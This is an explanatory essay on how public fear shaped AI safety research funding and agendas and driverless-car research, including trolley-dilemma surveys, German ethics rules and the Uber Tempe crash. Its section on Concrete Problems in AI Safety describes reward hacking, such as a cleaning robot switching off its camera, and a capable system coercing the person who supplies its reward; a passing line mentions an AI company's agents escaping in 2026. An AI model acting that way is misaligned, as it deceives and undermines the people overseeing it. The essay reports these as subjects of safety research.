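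They applied these questions to near-term systems, including driverless cars, before turning to machines that might surpass people. They compared research on such machines to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, and proposed work on systems that would not resist being shut down. The public's picture of runaway AI is therefore one part of the document's research programme, which also covers unemployment, liability and privacy.

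### Who got the money

On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The largest award listed for a centre, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for research on AI strategy and policy. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes a wide range of other projects. Three concerned machines that learn what people want by watching them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist, proposed methods of reasoning with guaranteed accuracy for systems such as self-driving cars. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, studied how an AI system can act cautiously in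 situations its designers did not anticipate.

The announcement came out the week a new "Terminator" film opened. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues. Although the institute was a charity founded to prevent catastrophes, it was trying to distance itself from the best-known image of an AI catastrophe, presumably because academics found that image embarrassing.

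Donors affected which research took place in 2015. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, an organisation that advises wealthy donors, added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. It wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that without its contribution, the extra projects would very probably have received no money from this programme, although some might have found it elsewhere.

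Open Philanthropy's reasons had little to do with popular opinion. Its staff had chosen AI as a priority in March 2015 because they thought advanced systems might cause a catastrophe. They also worried that public attention might lead to counterproductive regulation. This worry makes it unlikely that public alarm motivated their funding, though they could have shared the public's fear.

The awards don't follow the public's order of worries either. Job loss ranks above extinction in the polls and in the literature review in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). The institute funded work on employment, but the grant for a conference on AI and the future of work was $69,000, less than a twentieth of the award to Bostrom's centre. Conferences are cheaper than research centres, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities. Still, a programme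 designed around what most people feared would probably have spent more on jobs.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The grants left a gap. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the neural-network method behind most of the recent progress, was under-represented among the winners. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that dealt with it directly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge from the poor design of a real AI system. Their main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It isn't hostile, and it needn't be very clever. They used it to illustrate five problems:

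- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, and its designer rewarded it only for cleaning.
- Reward hacking, also called specification gaming: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the designer knows what a good result looks like but can't inspect every decision, such as whether to throw away a sweet wrapper or somebody's phone.
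- Safe exploration: the robot learns by trying things out, and one of the things it might try is putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in one kind of building and makes harmful mistakes in another, without noticing that its knowledge no longer applies.

The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the objective may be right, but it is impractical to check often enough whether the system meets it. The last two can arise even when the objective is right, because the system has learned too little or must take risks to learn more.

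The paper's treatment of side effects shows how a vague fear can become an experiment. A designer might subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for every change it makes to the room:

penalty = d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the room at the start, s is its present state and d measures the distance between them. The formula fails because it gives the robot a reason to prevent all change, so the robot will try to stop other people from moving the furniture. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box may hurt someone. Amodei and his co-authors proposed testing such penalties in a simulated room full of vases, with a new layout each time, to see whether a system could learn to avoid obstacles that nobody had told it to avoid.

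A machine that resists human interference is close to the popular idea of runaway AI, though the robot in this example has no wish for power and resists only because of a badly chosen formula. The paper describes a more frightening possibility under reward hacking, several pages into a discussion of sensors and board-game scores. If a person supplies the reward, a capable system could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it.

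The researchers wrote that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent agents with faulty objectives, and they cited Bostrom's book as the example. They set these scenarios aside because, in their opinion, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and invoking them encouraged imprecise speculation. They expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable, but they found the risk of larger accidents hard to estimate and didn't claim that the extreme scenarios were impossible.

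People who worried about superintelligence clearly helped to fund and shape "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a "futurist community" had already discussed several of their ideas, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards. Co-author Paul Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme, which had also given money to another co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, for a summer school. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy to assess the programme's first round of applications.

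But the five problems have different histories. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, because a robot helicopter that learns by trial and error can crash. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had also long studied what happens when new data differ from old data. Researchers had done less work on side effects and reward hacking, which are closest to Bostrom's concern with mistaken goals. Concern about runaway AI probably made the most difference there. Even reward hacking had already come up in practice. Engineers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design a timekeeping circuit and got one that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer instead.

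Another group of researchers took a much calmer public position in the same year. Horvitz had helped to set up a Stanford project to study AI's effects over a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the project's origins to the AAAI panel, and his plan for the study included loss of control. Yet the project's first report, in September 2016, was mainly about AI in a typical North American city in 2030, including transport, health care and policing. The study panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and worried that public misunderstanding could lead to harmful regulation.

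Both groups moved the discussion away from superintelligence. The Stanford panel looked only about fifteen years ahead and at particular uses of AI. *Concrete Problems* still dealt with the mechanisms that might make a future system dangerous, but looked for small versions of them in existing systems. A laboratory could start work on those immediately, which is probably one reason the paper proved useful to researchers who had no interest in debating whether AI could end the world.

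### What came first in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing AI risk. The main events happened close together, so this section gives them in order, alongside American polls from the period.

| Date | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center |
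| January 2023 | 55% are very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Monmouth University |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on large AI models, with £100 million |
| 30 May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
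| August 2023 | 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited, according to Pew |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |

Monmouth had also asked about AI's threat to humanity's existence in 2015, when 44% were worried. More than half of Americans had at least some of this fear two months before the pause letter, so the letter can't have created it, although ChatGPT and the publicity around it might have increased it. Pew found that concern rose by fourteen points, but we can't tell from its figures whether that spring's warnings contributed, because the period also included the release of GPT-4 and millions of people's first conversations with a chatbot, as well as the letter and the extinction statement.

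Events in Britain also offer evidence about influence, though the polls in the table are American. When ministers announced the taskforce in April, they stressed British AI capability and wider use of AI as well as safety. In May, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had written a newspaper essay in April calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce turned mainly to safety, and in November it became the institute.

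A small number of researchers, investors and executives evidently had direct access to the prime minister while the policy was changing. Public concern may have made him more willing to listen, and a summit on an unfamiliar subject would have brought him little credit. But the advisers' priorities explain much better than public concern alone why the new institute tested advanced models for dangerous abilities instead of studying job losses, which voters also feared.

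### Funding and official agendas since the summit

Research funding has grown considerably since the $7 million of 2015. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy set up a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within months. Britain's institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the contributors.

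Taxpayers, charities and AI companies all pay into this last fund, and officials and academics help to select the projects, so it is hard to say whose fear it reflects, if anybody's. Its subject matter is easier to trace, because proposals to make AI systems controllable, or to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check, come directly from the agendas of 2015 and 2016.

Governments have changed their emphasis in ways that public opinion doesn't explain. In February 2025 British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute and gave more prominence to crime and national security. In June the American government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its equivalent. Pew's measure of concern had barely changed, going from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A new administration in Washington and a new government in London are more likely causes. The new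 names didn't necessarily change the work, however, and the British institute started its alignment fund after it was renamed.

The Future of Life Institute asked for research in its 2015 letter, but in its September 2025 statement it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Campaigners who once relied on the authority of scientists now want the public's consent as well. If the campaign succeeds, public opinion may influence research more than it did when the field began.

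### Three explanations of the field

The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that defining it broadly, as all work to prevent harm from AI, conflicts with how many people in the field talk about it. Under the broad definition, fear of runaway AI can't have created the field, because engineers had already verified automated systems for preventing aircraft collisions. The question is more open for the narrower work on alignment and loss of control.

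The best case that public fear created AI safety research begins with the AAAI panel, which met partly because of popular anxieties, and with Weld and Etzioni's warning that society would reject unsafe agents. Films and novels had made the danger easy to imagine long before there was any system to study. Researchers and donors grew up with those stories, so fear could have influenced them without appearing in a poll. This is plausible but very hard to test. The testable parts of the explanation have less support. The panel mostly recommended reassuring the public, the first big donors gave other reasons for funding the research, and the grants didn't match the public's main worries.

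A stronger explanation is that a small group of concerned people built the field and public attention came later. This fits the order of events, from Bostrom's book to the conference, the letter, the grants and *Concrete Problems*. "Expert concern" is a slightly generous label for it, because Selman recalls that the early warnings came from outside AI, and the people who mattered most in 2014 and 2015 included a philosopher and two technology entrepreneurs. More AI researchers joined once their own systems had improved. The claim that the public then followed is also too simple, because many people were worried by 2015 and no comparable earlier poll shows whether their fear was new.

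In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace the research field to a small community that combined concern about existential risk with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and careers. They say the community developed and spread its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, adds in its summary of a talk by Shazeda Ahmed that members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gave them a continuing influence on public debate.

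Open Philanthropy's account of the 2015 grants supports this description. Open Philanthropy disclosed that several applicants were friends, former colleagues or associates of its staff. The executive director of one applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared a house with two staff members. Reviewers and applicants always overlap to some extent in a field with few specialists, but here many of them also belonged to the same social movement.

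Ahmed draws a harsher conclusion in the interview *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. Its description presents the field as a community sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing, and much of the field as rooted in American hostility to China. The history before 2016 gives the claim about China little support, since the AAAI report, the 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems* hardly concern international rivalry. The claim about urgency fits forecasts and web forums better than it fits the research papers. *Concrete Problems* has a measured tone, and its experiments can fail regardless of what the experimenter believes about extinction.

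Close social ties can explain why a field received money, but they don't show that its concerns are mistaken. The early grants also went to established academics such as Stuart Russell and Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president. Open Philanthropy was pleased that the reviewers had favoured neither the mainstream academics nor the existing safety community, but it had helped to fund the process it was judging, and outsiders can't check because rejected proposals are confidential. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the criticism more sympathetically, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

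The remaining explanation is that companies spread the fear because it helps sell their products. A warning that a system might be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Strict rules could protect established firms from smaller competitors, and in May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of encouraging fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models, and LeCun made a similar complaint about lobbying. Both had already engaged with the subject, Ng as a member of the AAAI panel and LeCun as a signer of the 2015 letter.

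This doesn't explain the field's origins, because the panel, Bostrom's book and the first grants all came years before OpenAI or Anthropic had a chatbot to sell. It is a more convincing explanation of publicity since 2023. Executives can both believe a warning and profit from it, so what they give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when Americans were about as worried as they had been the previous summer. The company's decisions after its agents escaped in 2026 are a more recent and more expensive test of what it will give up.

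## Did fear of driverless cars decide what their researchers study?

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) dates the first benchmark test of autonomous driving in realistic city conditions to 2007. The engineers who built those cars had to make them detect other road users, predict their movements and stop in time, however the public felt about the work. Public unease is a likelier cause of research on whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting somebody, and of acceptance research, which studies people's reluctance to ride in driverless cars.

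### Whom should the car hit?

The question about victims comes from moral philosophy. In 1967 Philippa Foot described a runaway tram heading for five people, who will die unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers call this the trolley problem, and they vary its details to find out what people's moral judgements depend on. Goodall (2016) gives a version for cars in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. A child runs into the road near the mouth of a tunnel. The car can't brake in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

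Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan put dilemmas like this to Americans in six online surveys between June and November 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% of 451 participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

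Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, they rated how likely they would be to buy a car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. It fell to 19 for a car that minimised deaths, when participants imagined that they and a family member would die. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer would prefer one that protected its passengers.

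A government could solve the problem by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but most participants disliked that too. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers concluded that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. As an illustration, if driverless cars saved 1,000 lives a year and the law saved 10 more, the law would take a century to make up for a one-year delay. The real figures are unknown, but the researchers considered these dilemmas unlikely, so the law should save far fewer lives than the cars themselves.

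These were opinions about cars that nobody could yet buy, from paid online participants who don't necessarily represent the American public. The researchers warned that attitudes might change because the issue was so new. The gap between approving of a car and wanting to buy it appeared in more than one survey, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

It is less clear that the public feared being sacrificed before researchers asked about it. In the first survey, participants were more confident that cars should minimise deaths than that manufacturers would program them to, so they mostly expected cars to favour their passengers too much. Bonnefon and colleagues were anticipating a reaction. They thought such crashes, however rare, would have too much weight in public decisions because of their emotional force. Research on the dilemma had begun by 2014, four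 years before a self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, so that crash can't have prompted it.

Later evidence suggests that the concern is real but modest. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* describes a survey in which 1,006 people divided 100 points among ten legal, technical and ethical challenges. The ethical dilemma received the most points, whether or not participants had come across it before, but its average was only 13.8, compared with 10 under an equal split. People may also give weight to a problem because a researcher listed it.

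### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team that included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw pictures of a driverless car about to crash and clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each session contained 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the others tested six characteristics of the potential victims, with two dilemmas for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number. The software also varied whether the car would have to swerve, whether passengers or only pedestrians were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made nine factors in all. Because they varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one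 separately. For age, the effect is

Pr(spared, if young) − Pr(spared, if old)

averaged over all the other features of the dilemma. It came to 0.49. Since a visitor had to spare one side, this means that visitors chose the younger characters roughly three-quarters of the time. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong. Visitors cared much less about whether the car stayed on course or whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.

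Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and visitors from there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin America, plus France and some territories with French ties. Visitors from this cluster had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and the physically fit. Visitors from more unequal countries were more inclined to spare people of high status.

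Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so even their 40 million decisions can't show what whole populations want. The format is a more serious problem. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that it produced the apparent wish to value lives unequally. A visitor who saw a child and an old man had to choose which one the car would kill, and couldn't answer that it should ignore their ages. When Bigman and Gray changed the format, people preferred equal treatment. The Moral Machine results may therefore reliably show whom people would save if they had to choose, but not what they want manufacturers to program.

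### What Germany decided

Germany's transport minister had already appointed a commission to write ethical rules. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules, most of which concern matters such as liability, personal data and handing control back to a driver. Four deal with dilemmas or unavoidable crashes:

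- Designers must try to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting where a car can operate and making it drive defensively.
- If a crash is unavoidable, the car must protect people ahead of animals and property.
- Programmers can't settle a genuine choice between one life and another in advance in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Programmers must not offset one victim against another, though they may try to reduce the number of injuries in general.

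The last rule seems to contradict itself, because reducing the number of injuries may mean that one person is hurt instead of several. The commission's answer depends on when the programmer makes the decision. Before anyone knows who will be in a crash, a rule that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms. The commission compared this to vaccination, which is worth having even though a few people will suffer side effects. But once particular people are in danger, a car must not kill one person to save several others. The members couldn't agree about cases where all the possible victims are already in danger and the only question is how many will survive.

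The ban on considering age goes against one of the three strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment. The commission reported more than a year before Awad and colleagues published those results, and its reasoning followed German constitutional law, under which the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Awad and colleagues didn't argue that governments had to follow public opinion, but they warned of a strong backlash if a car ever sacrificed children in a dilemma. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Public unease helped put the question on an official agenda, but it didn't determine the answer.

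### Braking or swerving

Many engineers thought it was a mistake to ask which victim a driverless car should choose. The headline of Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) sums up their complaint. A car can usually stop if it detects a hazard early enough to choose between victims, and there is usually little else it can do when it detects the hazard too late to stop.

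Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h when its sensors detect a person ahead. Suppose that it takes 0.3 seconds to respond and that, on a dry road, it can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. That gives about 4 metres for the delay and 12 for the braking, or 16 in all. If the person is 20 metres away, the car stops and nobody has to choose a victim. If the person is 10 metres away, the car can't stop, but it can't get out of the way either. Even if it used all its grip for steering, it would move sideways by only about 0.7 metres and hit the person at full speed. Braking would reduce the impact to about 36 km/h.

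There is a real choice only when the car has enough room to swerve but too little to stop. The table covers the case where the car has to move two metres sideways to miss the person.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve | Impact speed if the car brakes from the swerving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 14 m | 22 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 57 m | 28 m | 77 km/h |

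At 50 km/h, the choice exists only if the person is between 14 and 16 metres away, and braking makes any collision fairly slow. At 100 km/h, it exists across a range of almost 30 metres, and the car may still hit the person at a deadly speed after braking. The calculation also overstates how well a car can swerve, because a real car needs time to build up sideways movement. The engineers' objection is therefore strong on city streets, where most pedestrians are, and weaker on fast roads.

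Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response. She relies on the car's limited information and the physics of tyres. On a fast road, a swerve might save the person ahead, but it leaves less grip for braking and takes the car towards something it may have misidentified. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also recommends braking as the default. This default is easier to test than a ranking of victims, and it doesn't require the car to identify them.

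A driverless car would have much poorer information than the Moral Machine assumed. Its sensors estimate the position and speed of objects, and its software attaches probabilities to those estimates. In Goodall's example, the software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports that distinguishing people by age or sex would depend on vehicles and roadside equipment sharing data, which was still a decade or more away. A camera might distinguish a small child from an adult by height, but it can't recognise a doctor or an executive. Awad and colleagues admitted that it was unrealistic to assume complete certainty, but said they had needed to do so to keep the experiment manageable.

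### Risk in ordinary driving

Defenders of the dilemma have good replies. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring it, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument". Bonnefon and colleagues pointed out that even very unlikely events will happen once there are millions of driverless cars. Programmers also can't avoid the question, because even a simple rule like "always brake" affects who gets hurt.

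Goodall's reply is more useful to an engineer. He agrees that the trolley problem is a poor model of driving, but argues that ordinary driving decisions, such as how closely to follow another car or how much room to give a pedestrian, constantly distribute risk. Programmers make these decisions in advance for a whole fleet, so a tiny difference in risk eventually changes how many people are injured.

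He describes a Google patent in which a car waits behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic lights. Moving to the left-hand lane would improve the view but create new risks. The software multiplies the magnitude of each bad outcome by its probability. A collision with a vehicle coming from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, which gives a penalty of 3. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Smaller items bring the total to 8, or 58 if the car needs to turn right at the lights. The car should change lanes only if the better view is worth more than the total penalty. The figures are illustrative, but whoever sets the real ones decides how much weight to give a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's delay.

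Another patent describes a car that moves slightly away from a large truck when travelling between it and a small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would suffer a few more crashes and truck drivers a few fewer, without anybody having agreed to it. This seems to fail the German commission's condition that programming should reduce everyone's risk equally. It raises the same moral issue as the tunnel case, but in a situation that engineers deal with every day.

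Dilemma research has had some influence on design, though it is hard to find much. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that a car should use a separate ethical procedure only when every available action would endanger its passengers, endanger other road users or break a traffic rule. The model represents vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, so it cannot represent most of the Moral Machine's characters. Nuro, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, says a vehicle with nobody inside can put people's safety ahead of its contents. But *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* found comparatively little discussion of trolley problems in the industry's reports.

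Other critics want to replace the dilemma altogether. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) calls it "grossly misleading" and calls for researchers to analyse real engineering problems instead. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing a driverless car's common sense as part of checking that it follows the rules of the road. Examiners give people a short driving test and assume that common sense will guide them in situations the test didn't cover, but the paper argues that examiners shouldn't assume this of a driverless car. They would look for driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

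An examiner might, for example, roll a ball from between two parked cars to see whether the driverless car slows down in case a child follows. Unlike a trolley problem, this test has an outcome that engineers can measure and improve. Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable driving, and a cautious car that frustrates the drivers behind it may be safe but unpredictable. People have far more experience of ordinary driving than of choosing who dies in a crash, so public opinion could help with that decision.

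Some dilemma researchers have also moved toward more realistic driving situations. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that such dilemmas greatly exaggerate the moral decisions in everyday driving, and recommends studying situations such as overtaking a slow vehicle. *Goodness behind a wheel* examines people's moral judgements in realistic traffic simulations.

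### Making people willing to ride

Acceptance research is more directly connected to public fear, because that fear is its subject. AAA surveyed drivers in 2016 and described their fear as a potential concern for the car industry. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) quotes AAA's John Nielsen, who called education "the key to addressing consumer hesitation" about automated features. The title of *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) goes further and attributes reluctance to bias. That is hard to justify if people are reluctant because they want more evidence of safety or have nothing to gain from the cars.

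Some of this research is about design. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded *Design guidelines for acceptable, transparent, and safe AVs in urban environments*, which covers how to increase user acceptance and how a driver's mental state affects safety. One common idea is to explain the car's behaviour to its passengers, for instance on a screen that shows why it has stopped. Another is to put lights or messages on the outside of the car, because pedestrians have no driver to make eye contact with.

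Engineers can build these designs, but a rise in trust isn't enough to show that they work. An explanation could make passengers trust a dangerous car. If pedestrians learn to rely on a light that means "safe to cross", some may step into the road without checking that the car, and any car in the next lane, has stopped. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people cross at the right moment as well as whether they like the display.

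A study from the University of California, San Diego, shows why better displays might not be enough. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports that Behram Wali, who studies urban planning, led an analysis of survey answers from 4,631 American adults on a Pew Research Center panel. More than 62% said they probably or definitely wouldn't want to ride in a driverless vehicle. About 85% expected job losses. Just over 46% thought widespread use of the cars would widen the income gap, and about 6% expected the gap to narrow.

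Wali argues that willingness to use driverless cars is directly tied to these economic fears, but people with more education and higher incomes were both more willing to ride and more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality. So expecting economic harm doesn't always keep people out of the cars, perhaps because these people don't expect to be harmed themselves. KPBS covered the study in 2026 but doesn't say when Pew questioned the panel, so the 62% may reflect older opinions.

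The study covers more than safety, but it is still research on whether the public will accept driverless cars. In its statement, the university says economic worries could "impede widespread AV adoption". Wali recommends retraining, stronger social safety nets and fair access to the cars, which might be good policies even if they didn't make anyone more willing to ride.

### Users or citizens?

In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) object to the assumption behind much of this work that people who learn about the technology will accept it and then adopt it. That assumption treats people as future users, when they are also citizens with opinions about what should happen on their streets. Stilgoe and Cohen also dispute that the technology is well defined. A city with a few shared taxis would be very different from one in which every household had its own driverless car, so asking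 people whether they accept "driverless cars" leaves out much of what they might want to discuss.

Both researchers had contributed to a public dialogue for Britain's Department for Transport on the acceptability of connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which McCool (2019) reported in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*. Stilgoe wrote elsewhere that badly governed driverless cars could create new dangers, increase congestion and make cities less liveable. A carmaker can do little about most of these problems by redesigning a screen, but a city council could limit where the cars go.

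Acceptance researchers can fairly answer that a safe car won't save lives if nobody uses it, and that companies need to know what their customers dislike. Safety also matters to people outside questionnaires about riding. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses what 4,860 British and 1,890 American respondents wrote about the vehicles in their own words. Their answers tended to emphasise safety and mentioned concerns more often than hopes. Stilgoe and Cohen's criticism is therefore stronger as an argument about who should make decisions than as evidence that researchers have misjudged what worries people.

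### How much research did the fear produce?

The Moral Machine's fame is a poor measure of how many researchers study dilemmas, though it makes the field look large. The closest thing to a count that Hölzer cites is a 2023 review by Poszler and colleagues of publications that apply ethical theories to driverless cars' decisions. Most didn't mention technical implementation, which suggests that they had little direct effect on engineering but doesn't show how large the field is compared with research on perception, prediction or validation (checking that a system is safe in the conditions it will meet). Any percentage would be a guess without a proper comparison, which would need similar searches of the same databases and a rule for papers that fit two categories, such as a study of whether pedestrians understand a car's lights. Citation counts would also be misleading, because critics cite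 the Moral Machine to reject it.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes engineers as working mostly on technical capabilities while AI ethicists discuss moral dilemmas. If that is right, few of the people running surveys would otherwise have been improving sensors. Both lines of research probably added to the work on driverless cars without taking many engineers away from technical work, though they may have competed with engineering for grants and government attention.

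## What goes wrong with driverless cars?

After a driverless car crashes, investigators can often tell whether detection, prediction or braking went wrong, because the car records what its sensors detected and how its software responded. Public records describe two crashes almost second by second. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco, in October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the street.

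### Tempe, March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving equipment, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road at night. The software was doing all the driving, but the car wasn't fully driverless because an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

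| Seconds before impact | What the software took the pedestrian for | Where it expected her to go, and its response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
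| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software detects an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lanes, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

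Uber had also restricted the car's emergency braking. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so in an emergency the software waited one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake hard. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though people are more likely to survive if the car brakes hard before hitting them.

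The Volvo came with its own automatic braking, but Uber had set it to switch off during self-driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The result is probably optimistic, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the margin is large.

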